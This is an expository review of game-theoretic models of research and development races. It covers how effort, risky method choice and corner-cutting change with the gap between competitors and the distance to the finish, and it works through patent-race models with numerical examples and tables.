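# Do competitive races increase risk-taking as the prize nears? Theory and evidence from research and development races

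## What it means for risk to rise near the end of a race

A research race is a contest in which several firms, laboratories or states work towards the same result, and the first to reach it takes all or most of the reward. The best-studied kind is the patent race, because a patent goes to one inventor and shuts out the rest. Aircraft makers competing to build a military plane to a government's specification and scientists competing for credit are in much the same position. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, trace this winner-take-all rule to the nature of knowledge: a second team that makes the same discovery adds nothing. They also point out that usually nobody can find out how far behind the losers were when the race ended, so it is hard to pay a runner-up as a tennis tournament does. The rule is an idealisation, since real runners-up often earn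 something, though disproportionately little.

The common expectation that competitors in a research and development race grow more reckless as the prize gets closer covers several claims, because "reckless" and "closer" each have at least three meanings and the leader may behave differently from the follower.

### Three kinds of risk

Effort is the money or work a competitor spends per unit of time to move faster. It is a risk in the sense that the competitor loses it if somebody else wins.

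Variance choice is the choice between a steady method and a gamble whose results vary more. An example adapted from Dasgupta and Maskin shows how it differs from effort. Suppose a project's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Spending more might move the range to 4.5 to 5.5, which raises the average. Switching to a less predictable method might widen the range to 3 to 6, which leaves the average at 4.5 but makes very good and very bad results more likely. Against a rival whose result falls between 4 and 5, either the steady method or the gamble wins half the time. But the gamble's wins tend to be bigger, because a third of the time it scores above 5, which the rival cannot match. The gamble therefore raises the expected prize by about 12% in this example if the prize grows with quality, but doesn't change it if the prize is fixed and the firm is level with its rival.

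Corner-cutting means saving time by reducing testing, quality or safety. It raises the chance of a defect or an accident, which may only show up after the race is over, and some of the harm may fall on customers or other competitors. Outsiders can mistake corner-cutting for greater effort, because both help the firm finish sooner.

### Three ways of being near

A competitor can be near the end of a race because few steps remain, because a deadline is close, or because a rival just behind or just ahead could finish first.

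"Few steps remain" can mean few steps to the prize or few steps to a finished product, and the two can differ. Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002), in *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, note that most patent races end before the research is complete. For example, a drug company can patent a drug before showing that it works or is safe, so the company may be one step from the patent while still years from having a drug that patients can take.

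In the human genome race, a rival's approach had an effect separate from the other two. In 1998 the private company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the genome first. Doraszelski (2003) recounts in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* that the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply stepped up its pace during 1999, although the challenge had not changed how much sequencing was left to do.

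A firm can take more risk late in a race even while it cuts its effort and is still far from finishing. In an invented example, two firms, Ash and Birch, are building a battery to a carmaker's specification. The work has ten steps, the first to deliver wins a contract worth $100 million, and the offer lapses at the end of December. By mid-November Ash has done nine steps and Birch four. Ash needs three weeks for its last step and has no reason to change anything, so it keeps its staff, sticks to the chemistry it knows and runs every safety test. Birch would need four months at its usual pace, which is too slow to win, so it lets half its staff go and puts the rest onto an untried chemistry with one chance in twenty of producing a finished battery before Ash does. The gamble is worth taking as long as it costs less than $5 million.

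Suppose instead that Birch has also done nine steps. Each firm then needs three weeks, the last of them for safety tests. Gambling on an untried chemistry would now be foolish for either firm. But a firm that skips the tests is certain to win if the other runs them, and has an even chance if the other skips them too. In both cases, skipping adds one half to the chance of winning, which is worth $50 million, so a firm would run the tests only if its expected loss from faulty batteries were larger than that. Ash is one step from the finish and six weeks from the deadline in both versions, so the fall in gambling and the rise in corner-cutting come from the smaller gap between the firms.

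### A few tools from game theory

A best reply is the action that serves a competitor best, given what the others do. When Ash and Birch are level and faulty batteries cost less than $50 million, each firm's best reply is to skip the tests, whether or not its rival runs them. If every competitor's action is a best reply to the others, none can gain by changing alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it isn't necessarily good for the competitors. If both firms skip the tests, each still wins half the time, as it would if both had tested, but each now risks a faulty battery.

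Backward induction means solving a race from its end. For example, a firm with no rival might be two steps from a prize of 100, with money one period later worth 80% of money now. In each period it can work slowly, paying 10 for a 50% chance of completing a step, or fast, paying 18 for a 75% chance. On the last step, working fast is worth 52.5 on average and working slowly 50, so the firm works fast. One step earlier, success brings the firm only to a position worth 52.5 instead of the prize of 100. With less at stake, working slowly is better (18.3 against 16.9). The firm therefore speeds up as it nears the end, even without a rival. Judd and colleagues prove this more generally in their model, where a firm that has no competitor left never invests less as it moves towards completion. So a rise in effort late in a project is not, on its own, evidence that competition caused it.

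With two firms, the same authors look for a Markov perfect equilibrium. Each firm follows a rule that sets its investment for every pair of positions (for example, seven steps completed against the rival's five), regardless of how the firms got there. The two rules form an equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other from every pair of positions, including those the race never reaches. This last condition means a firm cannot deter its rival by threatening to spend ruinous sums if it would not want to spend them when the time came.

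The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A laboratory with a constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year has about a 4% chance of making its discovery in the next month, and an average wait of two years. Because the rate is constant, the average remaining wait never shrinks. After five years without a discovery, the laboratory still has two years to go on average.

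### The memoryless models

The first game-theoretic models of patent races assume exactly this. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, gave one of the earliest, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a close relative in 1980. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, sets the model out as follows. Several firms compete for a prize worth V. At the start each firm i chooses a hazard rate xᵢ, once and for all, and pays a lump sum c(xᵢ) for it; higher rates cost more. If r is the interest rate and X is the sum of all the firms' hazard rates, firm i's expected profit is

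xᵢV / (r + X) − c(xᵢ).

The firm's chance of winning is its share of the total, xᵢ/X, and the average wait until somebody makes the discovery is 1/X.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's model under the same main title, changed one thing. Firms pay c(xᵢ) as a running cost, and stop paying when somebody wins. Leaving out a fixed entry fee, expected profit becomes

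(xᵢV − c(xᵢ)) / (r + X).

With a prize of 1, an interest rate of zero and a cost of x²/2, the two formulas give these equilibria (hazard rates per year, waits in years):

| Firms | Loury: hazard rate of each | Loury: average wait | Loury: spending of each | Lee and Wilde: hazard rate of each | Lee and Wilde: average wait | Lee and Wilde: expected spending of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
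| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.111 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.094 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.107 |

When another rival joins, each firm reduces its effort in Loury's model but increases it in Lee and Wilde's. Reinganum (1982) explains the difference in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*. If firms pay everything up front, an extra rival lowers each firm's chance of winning but doesn't change its costs. If they pay as they go, an extra rival also makes the spending end sooner, so expected costs fall too. She finds the running cost more realistic, since real firms can give up once they have lost. Vickers thinks the choice is harder, because laboratories are a sunk cost but researchers' wages are not. He also regards the contradiction as partly an illusion, because one model measures effort as a lump sum and the other as a rate. The last column supports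 this view, since each firm works at a faster rate but for a shorter time, and its expected total spending falls. In both models, more rivals mean more total effort across the industry and an earlier discovery.

Reinganum's own model gives firms more freedom, letting them change their spending from day to day and react to how much knowledge each of them has gathered. In equilibrium, they never react to knowledge, and spending depends only on the date. Spending rises as time passes. Vickers attributes this rise, which resembles the pattern in question, to two features of the set-up. Firms oddly discount their costs over time but not the prize, and there is a fixed end date after which they cannot win it.

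The end date matters even without the mismatch in discounting. At an interest rate of zero, where the mismatch disappears, Reinganum's formula for two firms and a prize of 1 gives each firm a hazard rate of 0.67 long before the deadline, 0.76 a year before it and 1.00 on the last day. Early on, a firm that fails today can try again tomorrow, so success today is worth less than the full prize. On the last day the firm has no later chance, so success is worth the full prize. When Vickers discounts prize and costs alike and moves the end date to infinity, spending becomes constant, at the same level as in Lee and Wilde's model. A deadline can therefore raise effort even in a contest where nobody makes visible progress.

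These models do not address the other two kinds of nearness, because in them past work, whether a firm's own or its rival's, does not affect the chance of future success. Let e⁻ᶻ be the chance that z units of knowledge are not enough to make the discovery. For a firm that already has u units and has not succeeded, the chance that z more will also fall short is e⁻⁽ᵘ⁺ᶻ⁾/e⁻ᵘ, which is again e⁻ᶻ. No firm is therefore ever ahead of another, and the discovery never gets closer. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, conclude that such a contest is not a race, "because no firm can ever pull ahead". Vickers says much the same of the whole group of models.

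A further limitation, which matters more for the later parts of the question, is that a firm in these models chooses only its level of effort, x. Raising x shortens the average time to discovery and narrows the spread of possible times by the same proportion, so a firm cannot choose a riskier method over a steadier one with the same average time. The models also include no tests that a firm could skip.

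The memoryless models may still fit some kinds of research. Reinganum reads the constant hazard rate as a description of near-total ignorance, in which, given no success so far, each new piece of knowledge is as likely as any other to be the one that works. Firms in a search like that have no approaching finish to react to. In most projects people call races, though, a team can see that it has a working prototype and the other team does not. Doraszelski accounts for this by letting a firm's hazard rate depend on its accumulated knowledge as well as its current spending. The memoryless models are the special case in which accumulated knowledge has no effect. Older models divide the project into stages that a firm must complete in order, and in the version Vickers analyses, firms try hardest when they are close together and have few stages left.

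## How effort changes as firms near completion

When one firm can get ahead of another, competition may end soon after the race begins. Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that a head start of a single day can make the other firm give up, even when luck plays a large part in who makes the discovery.

### Why a tiny lead can end a race

In their first model, a firm decides only whether to stay in or quit for good. Staying in costs a fixed amount per month, and a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, meaning the time it has spent on the research. At first, a month of research costs more than its expected return, so a firm gains from starting only if it expects to stay in until its hazard rate is high. The prize is large enough for one firm to expect a profit, but if two firms stayed in until the discovery, each would lose money on average.

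Suppose one firm starts a day before the other and both gain experience at the same speed, so the leader stays a day ahead for as long as it keeps going. Eventually the leader has enough experience to expect a profit even if the follower never quits, and from then on it will certainly stay. The follower, a day behind, still expects a loss at that point, so it should quit. Both firms can foresee this. A week earlier, the follower knows that it will quit within the week, and that until then its research will cost more than it is likely to earn, so it should already quit then. The same reasoning applies to the week before that, and so on back to the start, which means the follower never enters.

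This outcome is called epsilon-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. The follower gives up because it can never get ahead in experience, even though it would have almost as good a chance of winning as the leader if both firms carried on. Fudenberg and colleagues argue that a follower competes only if it has some hope of leapfrogging, which means jumping into the lead rather than winning by luck from behind. The argument also requires a prize too small for both firms to expect a profit from racing to the end, since otherwise neither would quit.

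### How stages and slow news keep the follower in

Dividing the project into stages makes leapfrogging possible. In the second model, a firm has to make a preliminary invention before it can start on a patentable design. A follower lucky enough to make the preliminary invention first takes the lead, and its rival may then quit. Both firms may therefore work on the first stage even though the prize is too small to keep both in the race to the end.

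If a firm's chance of making the preliminary invention grows with experience, though, a follower will drive its rival out only if it makes the invention early. Later, the rival will stay in because it also expects to make the invention soon. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower may quit at once, work for a set time and then quit, or stay in unless the leader passes the first stage early enough.

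Leapfrogging can also happen without luck in research, if firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. In the third model, each firm chooses every month whether to rest, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It learns what its rival did only at the end of the month. If both firms finish in the same month, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are tied, each has an even chance of winning.

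Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 20. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would take one step. But if the leader were sure to take one step, the follower could tie by taking two and make 30 on average (half of 100, less 20). If the leader were sure to take two, the follower would quit, and the leader would have spent 15 more than it needed to. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize. The leader takes two steps with probability 60% and otherwise takes one, while the follower takes two with probability 30% and otherwise quits. The follower wins only 6% of the time, and its winnings just cover its costs on average.

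A follower two or more steps behind cannot catch up before the leader finds out, so it quits, and the leader finishes at the cheaper pace. With these numbers, two level firms both sprint, taking two steps a month, once they have four or fewer steps left. When they are further from the finish, sprinting all the way would cost each firm more than half the prize, its expected share, so they randomise instead. If the prize is 150, they start sprinting with six steps left.

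The longer firms take to learn of each other's moves, the further behind a firm can be and still compete. Halving this delay halves the largest gap at which a follower will compete. If firms learn of moves instantly, a firm competes only when it is exactly level with its rival, and epsilon-preemption returns.

### The leader, the follower and the gap

In these models firms have at most two speeds. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) lets effort vary more finely and makes progress depend partly on chance. In this model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them closes.

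Their main model resembles a tug-of-war. It tracks only the gap between firms, and a firm wins by getting far enough ahead. A firm can therefore be close to the prize only when it is well ahead, which makes the model hard to apply to behavior near the finish. Their second model gives each firm its own distance to the finish, and the same results hold under certain conditions.

A two-stage race of the second kind is small enough to solve by backward induction, using the equations in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021). The prize is 3. A firm working at effort x completes its current stage at a hazard rate of x per year, which costs x²/2 per year. There is no discounting, so a firm with no rival would have no reason to hurry. It would take 1/x years on average to complete a stage, at a total cost of x/2, so working more slowly would always cost less. All the effort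 in this example therefore comes from competition, whereas the lone firm in the earlier example with discounting sped up without a rival.

Let V be what the race is worth to a firm now, and W what it would be worth if the firm completed its current stage. One more unit of effort adds W − V to the firm's expected gain per year, and the cost of that extra unit is x, so the best effort is x = W − V. The firm's expected gain from its own work, after costs, is then x²/2 per year. In equilibrium this exactly offsets what it expects to lose through its rival's progress. If the rival works at effort y, and the rival's success would reduce the firm's position to a value of L, then

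x²/2 = y(V − L).

Start at the end, with both firms one stage from the prize. Winning brings 3 and losing brings nothing, so x = 3 − V and L = 0. Since the firms are level, y = x, and the equation reduces to V = x/2. Each firm's effort is therefore 2 and its position is worth 1. (It has an even chance of winning 3, and its expected costs are 0.5.)

Next, suppose the leader has one stage left and the follower two. If the leader succeeds, it wins 3. If the follower succeeds, the firms are level with one stage left, which is worth 1 to each. Write a for the leader's effort and b for the follower's. The leader's position is worth 3 − a and the follower's 1 − b, which gives two equations:

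a²/2 = b(2 − a) and b²/2 = a(1 − b).

The leader's effort is about 1.14 and the follower's is about 0.75. At the start of the race, both firms have two stages left. The firm that makes the first breakthrough becomes the leader, with a position worth 1.86, and the other becomes the follower, with a position worth 0.25. Each firm's effort at the start is about 1.08.

| Position | Effort of each firm | Value to each firm | Combined effort |
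| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level, two stages left | 1.08 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| One stage left against two | Leader 1.14, follower 0.75 | Leader 1.86, follower 0.25 | 1.89 |
| Level, one stage left | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

When the firms are level, each raises its effort from 1.08 with two stages left to 2 with one left. A gap lowers effort for both. If one firm has one stage left and the other has two, the leader works at 1.14 rather than 2, and the follower at 0.75 rather than 1.08. The leader eases off because its position is already worth 1.86, so winning would add only 1.14. The follower eases off because a breakthrough would only draw it level with its rival, and competing from there is expensive.

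The first breakthrough reduces combined effort, even though it brings one firm within a stage of the prize. The leader's effort rises from 1.08 to 1.14, but the follower's falls by more. In 60% of races, the leader then wins before the follower catches up. In the other 40%, the follower catches up and combined effort more than doubles.

How effort changes depends partly on the shape of the cost curve. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also found that the leader works harder than the follower in a two-stage race and that both increase their effort if the follower catches up. But Kocourek notes that they allowed a wider range of cost curves, and that with some of these a follower works at least as hard as it did at the start. The safer result is that effort is highest when both firms are one stage from the end. The position of the finish line therefore matters, and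 Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin let the prize-giver choose it.

Economists call the loss of effort after an early setback the discouragement effect. Cao (2014), in *Racing under uncertainty*, derived a similar effect for races in which progress is continuous and competitors may differ. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) lists several things that can weaken the effect, including prizes for winning intermediate stages. It also cites a 2014 model by Gelder in which a competitor that has fallen behind may far outperform the leader, because the loser faces a severe penalty. A follower that would go bankrupt if it lost might therefore compete much harder than the one in the example, which loses only what it has spent. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers's model in a laboratory and found that, contrary to the theory, leaders did not invest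 more than followers who were reasonably close.

A leader can also put off work because it gives too much weight to immediate costs. In *Chasing Contests* (2024), a leader with this bias starts late, while the follower works first and then stops. If the bias is mild, having a follower makes the leader start sooner.

### When past work keeps paying off

The two-stage example is still memoryless within each stage, so past work on an unfinished stage does not raise a firm's chance of completing it. Doraszelski lets all past work raise a firm's chance of success and reaches the opposite conclusion about which firm works harder.

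In his model, a firm's hazard rate is

λu + γz^ψ,

where u is its current effort and z its stock of knowledge, which fades over time if the firm does not renew it. The numbers λ and γ set how much each contributes. The exponent ψ determines whether an extra unit of knowledge helps less than the one before (below 1), equally (1) or more (above 1).

Doraszelski gives the example of a laboratory that grows cultures of bacteria. Cultures take time to grow, so a laboratory with many already under way may make the discovery without starting any more, and it can spend less. He calls this the pure knowledge effect. Because the leader has more knowledge, it cuts back more than the follower does. When ψ is 1, the follower works harder than the leader in every combination of parameters that Doraszelski could solve reliably.

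The follower usually loses, however. In one simulation, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock of knowledge both firms would have in the long run, and the follower starts with none. The follower works harder throughout, and the leader lets the gap shrink because it is still more likely to win. The follower wins about 14% of the races that end almost immediately, and about 28% once longer races are included.

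When each unit of knowledge helps more than the last, the leader has a strong reason to keep adding to its knowledge. A follower with little knowledge may work less than the leader, but once it has learned enough, it works harder than the leader. With ψ at 1, competition, measured by total spending, is most intense when the firms have unequal knowledge. In 74% of the cases Doraszelski solved with ψ at 2, it is most intense when their knowledge is equal.

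A rival's progress, by contrast, tends to make a firm with plenty of knowledge spend more, because the firm expects the race to end soon and will not have to keep up the spending for long. A larger prize makes this reaction more likely. In Doraszelski's simulations, however, the pure knowledge effect is stronger, so a leader close to a discovery may spend less and less.

Doraszelski cites supporting studies of real industries, including Lerner's study of disk-drive makers, which found that firms behind the leader were more likely to innovate. Lerner's finding is suggestive, but it is not a clean test of a race for one prize because disk-drive makers competed with each other repeatedly.

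The disagreement with Harris and Vickers depends on whether past work is useful on its own. Doraszelski's formula adds knowledge to current effort, so a firm with enough knowledge could win without further effort. He acknowledges that if knowledge only made current work more productive, the leader would have more reason to keep going, and the pattern would be closer to that in the stage models. His formula better suits projects that might still succeed if work stopped, such as a drug trial whose patients have all been treated, than projects that need more work to finish, such as a half-built aircraft.

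### When progress is hidden or slow to show

Firms usually do not know exactly how far their rivals have progressed. Kocourek studies a version of the two-stage race in which neither firm can see the other's first breakthrough. As time passes, each firm becomes more convinced that its rival has completed the first stage, but it never becomes certain, because a rival that had done so long ago would probably have won by now.

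A firm still on the first stage therefore becomes gradually more discouraged, and its effort falls. Its effort jumps when it makes its breakthrough, then keeps rising as the two firms become more likely to be level. So a firm can speed up during the last stage even though it has made no visible progress and has learned nothing new about its rival except that the rival has not yet won.

If both firms have completed the first stage but only one is known to have done so, the firm whose success is secret works harder because only it knows that they are level.

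A firm that could prove its breakthrough without revealing its methods would have to decide whether to announce it. An announcement would discourage a rival still on the first stage, but would spur on one that had already completed that stage or did so later. Kocourek finds that the decision depends on how difficult the research is, measured as the cost of effort times the interest rate, divided by the prize. Above about 0.17, the firm announces at once because its rival is likely to remain on the first stage for some time. Below about 0.11 it never announces, and in between it may delay. Once one firm has announced, the other never does. In the worked example the interest rate is zero, so neither firm would announce.

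By this measure, a larger prize favours secrecy. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide their resources between developing the product directly and looking for a technology that would speed up development. Very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing that technology. Competitors may therefore know least about the gap between them when the prize is largest.

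A firm may also have to wait for its own results. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, give the example of new drugs, which take a median of 7.3 years to get from the first human trial to approval. In their model, investors decide in turn how much to invest in a discovery that may be impossible. If results came back at once, investors would invest fully until repeated failures made the discovery look too unlikely, and then stop for good. If results are delayed, each investor must also consider that an attempt already under way might succeed first.

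In one example, investors start out 40% confident that the discovery is possible. If results take a year, they invest as much as they can for just under six months. Then nobody invests for just over six months, because too many attempts are still pending. As those attempts fail, the danger of being beaten falls, and investment resumes at 40% of its original level before falling further and stopping again. Investors who start out 90% confident gradually cut back but never stop completely. A surge in spending after a lull may therefore mean only that earlier attempts have failed, not that anyone is close to succeeding.

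### More effort is not yet more danger

As in the memoryless models, effort in these races only costs money and speeds up discovery. When the follower in the worked example catches up, the two firms' combined spending rises from 0.93 a year to 4. The model doesn't specify what the money buys, so the extra spending could make the work safer, as a second test rig might, or more dangerous, as night shifts might.

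A model of how hard firms work needs a further assumption to predict how much danger they create. Ding (2026) makes one explicitly in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. He considers an AI laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its system and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. The warning also suggests to a rival laboratory that the first one has made progress. This may lead the rival to work faster if it still has a chance of catching up, but discourages it if the lead is insurmountable. Ding separately assumes that working faster makes an accident more likely and that warned defenders can make one less likely. If the laboratory issues warnings only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce the expected risk on balance, even though they sometimes speed up the rival.

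## When firms choose riskier research methods

Whether a firm should choose a steady method or a gamble depends largely on whether it is ahead or behind.

Suppose two firms compete in rounds. In each round, both firms choose at the same time whether to play safe or gamble. Playing safe adds 1 to a firm's total. Gambling adds 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise adds nothing, for an average of 0.8. After the last round, the firm with the higher total wins a prize worth 1, and tied firms split it.

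With one round left and the follower one behind, the follower can expect this share of the prize:

| | Leader plays safe | Leader gambles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follower plays safe | 0 | 0.30 |
| Follower gambles | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The leader gets the rest, so it does best by playing safe, whatever the follower does. If both play safe, the follower is certain to lose. If the follower gambles instead, it has a 40% chance of drawing level, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2. The follower therefore gambles, even though gambling is slower on average, because finishing two behind is no worse than finishing one behind.

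If the firms are level, both choose the safe method. A firm that chose the risky method while its rival chose the safe one would win only 40% of the time, whereas the safe method would guarantee it half the prize.

### Why followers gamble and leaders usually don't

The same split can appear in a race that goes on indefinitely. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, models such a race, in which each firm chooses between a low-variance and a high-variance technology. He gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safe technology and the follower the risky one.

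Cabral had explained the logic in an earlier paper, *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000). In its model, a firm earns more in each period the further ahead it is, up to a maximum. A leader already earning the maximum has more to lose from being caught than to gain from extending its lead, so it wants the gap to stay as it is. A follower earning the minimum can only do better, so it wants the gap to change, even if the gap is as likely to widen as to narrow.

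In this earlier model, the risk comes from choosing a different research path from the rival, since neither path is riskier in itself. Cabral's example is two laboratories trying to develop a better superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance. Each must pick a type of ceramic to work with. If both pick the same ceramic, both succeed or both fail, and the gap between them stays the same. If they pick different ones, and each works half the time, the gap widens or narrows with probability one quarter each. The leader therefore wants to copy the follower, as the leading boat does in a two-boat sailing race, and the follower wants to avoid being copied. In equilibrium, each picks at random.

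If one ceramic is much more promising, both firms pick it, but if it is only slightly more promising, the leader picks it more often than the follower does. The follower accepts a lower chance of success in return for being different. This gamble can be its best reply even though it makes the follower fall further behind on average. Cabral's main proof covers leaders that are already well ahead, and he suspects that the best strategy is much more complicated with three or more firms.

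Two firms may both want to take risks when the race is close. In *Go for broke or play it safe?*, Anderson and Cabral (2007) model two players who can affect how much the gap between them varies but not its average movement. Patient players play it safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. The paper also gives a condition under which both take risks while neither is too far ahead, so a dominant player emerges quickly.

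This can happen if level firms earn little. Suppose level firms undercut each other until neither makes a profit, whereas a clear leader would earn 10 a year and its follower nothing. Each firm then gains on average from anything that separates them, since it has an even chance of becoming the leader. In the example with rounds, by contrast, level firms share the whole prize. Separating them does not raise their average payoff, so they avoid the gamble because its progress is slower.

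A follower may also try an unusual method simply because the usual one has become too expensive. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews 2016) also uses an example from superconductors. In the mid-1980s, most researchers expected the next advance to come from organic compounds. Bednorz and Müller, two scientists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, were not experts in organic compounds, and becoming experts would have taken a lot of time and money. They instead tried a class of minerals called perovskites and found one that superconducted at 30 kelvin, far above the previous record.

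In Andrews's model, the standard method costs the follower more the further behind it falls, because the follower has more knowledge to catch up on. A "crazy" method is less likely to work, but its cost does not depend on the gap. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method, and a single success then puts it in the lead. Even before either firm uses the crazy method, making it cheaper leads both to work less hard while they are close, because falling behind does less harm and a big lead is less profitable.

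### A race in which the follower can also quit

A follower that can leave the race has an alternative to gambling. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, a paper named after the long, desperate throw that a losing team makes in American football, works out when a follower does each. The progress of firm i, written kᵢ, changes over a short time dt according to

dkᵢ = (1 + aᵢπ) dt + aᵢσ dwᵢ.

The firm chooses aᵢ, which is 0 if it plays safe and 1 if it gambles. If it plays safe, it moves steadily at a speed of 1. If it gambles, its average speed is 1 + π and its progress varies randomly. The random shock, dwᵢ, averages zero and is independent of the rival's, and σ sets the size of the shocks. If π is negative, the gamble is slower on average than the safe method.

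The leading firm makes the discovery at a constant hazard rate λ and wins the prize P. The other firm cannot win unless it first takes the lead. Each firm pays c per unit of time while it stays in the race, discounts the future at rate r, and can quit for good at any moment. Liu looks for a Markov perfect equilibrium. Because the hazard rate is constant, the firms' positions matter only through the gap between them.

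A follower in this race never chooses the safe method. If it did, the leader could do the same and be certain to win, so the follower would do better to quit than to keep paying for research. The follower therefore uses the risky method, however low its average return, until it is so far behind that it gives up. If the risky method became hopelessly slow, or its results stopped varying, the follower would give up at the slightest gap, which is the epsilon-preemption that Fudenberg and colleagues found.

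What the leader does depends on how good the gamble is. Liu measures the race's profitability by φ = λP/c, which must be above 1 or even a lone firm would lose money. He then defines

f(φ) = √(2φ(√(φ² + 8) + φ) − 8) / (√(φ² + 8) + φ),

which rises from 0 towards 1 as the race becomes more profitable. There are three cases:

- If π is zero or negative (a low return), the leader always plays safe. If the follower overtakes it, the two swap roles and the old leader starts gambling.
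- If π/σ is at least f(φ)√(r + λ)/2 (a high return), both firms gamble all the time, because the gamble is so much faster on average that it is worth the risk even to the leader.
- If π/σ is above zero but below that threshold (a medium return), the leader plays safe while its lead is small and gambles once the follower is close to quitting.

Surprisingly, a leader with a medium lead takes a risk even though it already seems set to win. If the gamble succeeds, the follower quits and the leader can no longer lose. If it fails, the leader probably stays ahead anyway. With a small lead, a bad result could put the leader behind, so it accepts slower progress to avoid the risk.

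To put numbers on this, suppose that the prize is 100, each firm pays 10 a year, the leader's hazard rate is 0.5 a year, and the interest rate is 5%. Let σ be 1, so that a year of gambling typically leaves a firm about a year's steady progress above or below the gamble's average. The threshold for a high return is then 0.34, meaning that the gamble must be at least 34% faster than the safe method on average. Liu's equations give these results, with gaps measured in years of steady progress:

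| Average speed of the gamble (safe method = 1) | Return | Gap at which the follower quits | When the leader gambles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Low | 1.11 | Never |
| 0.5 | Low | 1.30 | Never |
| 1.0 | Low | 1.57 | Never |
| 1.2 | Medium | 1.98 | When more than 1.17 ahead |
| 1.4 | High | 2.22 | Always |

Even a gamble that makes no progress on average keeps the follower in the race until it is more than a year behind.

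A higher hazard rate for the leader can make the follower quit at either a larger or a smaller gap. Faster discoveries make the race more profitable, which encourages the follower to stay, but they also leave it less time to catch up. With the same numbers and a gamble as fast as the safe method, the follower quits at a gap of about 1.0 if the average wait for a discovery is six years, 1.6 if it is two years, and 1.0 again if it is about five weeks.

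Liu proves that these equilibria are unique among those that satisfy the standard equations for this kind of problem, but leaves open whether others exist. The pattern also holds if the follower can make the discovery too, at a lower rate than the leader, and if the loser gets a smaller prize. Liu uses the version with a loser's prize to study how to divide the prize money.

### What makes gambling a late event

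In Cabral's and Liu's models, a firm's choice of method depends on the gap between the firms, not on the distance to the finish. Cabral's races have no finish, and Liu's race ends at a constant hazard rate, so the expected time remaining never falls. A follower one year behind gambles whether the race has just started or has run for years.

Park (1987), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, comes closer to the common expectation. In Park's model, the innovation has two stages and the firms differ in their potential to innovate. Firms compete harder in the second stage, and the leader invests more than the follower. The follower is also more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that need the same effort on average. The late increase is in competitive effort, though, and the preference for risk comes from being behind. An observer of a late stage with a clear follower could therefore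 attribute a gamble to the approaching finish when the firm took it because it was behind.

A fixed end date can link gambling more directly to how near the finish is. In the example with rounds, a follower one behind must gamble in the last round or lose. With two rounds left, gambling and playing safe have the same expected value, 0.2 of the prize. If the follower plays safe, it enters the last round still one behind, a position worth 0.2. If it gambles, it has a 40% chance of drawing level, which is worth half the prize, and otherwise falls two behind and cannot catch up.

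With three rounds left, the follower does better by gambling at once (worth 0.248) than by playing safe (worth 0.2), because it can recover from a failure by succeeding in both remaining rounds. The deadline alone therefore doesn't make the follower wait. A follower that can only catch up by gambling has good reason to start early, and the deadline just stops it from delaying further.

Waiting becomes worthwhile if a follower can also catch up through ordinary luck. Change the example so that a safe step adds 1 only half the time and otherwise adds nothing, and a gamble adds 2 with probability 0.18. The gamble is again slower on average (0.36 a round against 0.5), and the leader again does best by playing safe. A follower one behind can now expect these shares of the prize, if it makes the best choice in every later round:

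| Rounds left | Safe step certain: play safe now | Safe step certain: gamble now | Safe step uncertain: play safe now | Safe step uncertain: gamble now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.248 | 0.246 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.135 |

When progress with the safe method is uncertain, the follower uses that method with three or two rounds left and switches to the risky one only in the last round. Before then, it can still catch up if the leader has a bad round and it has a good one, so it doesn't need to accept the risky method's slower progress. In the last round, so little time is left that the risky method gives it a better chance than hoping for good luck with the safe one.

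The further behind a follower is, the earlier it should gamble. A follower two behind with two rounds left should already gamble, since gambling is worth 0.076 and playing safe only 0.056. The choice depends on the size of the gap relative to the time left to close it by playing safe.

If the leader's remaining work is predictable, the day it will finish is also a deadline for the follower. In the earlier battery example, Birch gambled on an untried chemistry because Ash would finish in three weeks, well before the carmaker's offer expired. If nobody can predict when the discovery will come, as in Liu's race, the follower has no such deadline.

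### Do races make research riskier than society would want?

Society can benefit from variable research results because it uses only the better of two rival results, so one excellent result and one poor one are worth more than two average ones. But a gamble that benefits a firm may still be wasteful for everyone else. The question is whether a race leads firms to take more risk than the social benefit justifies.

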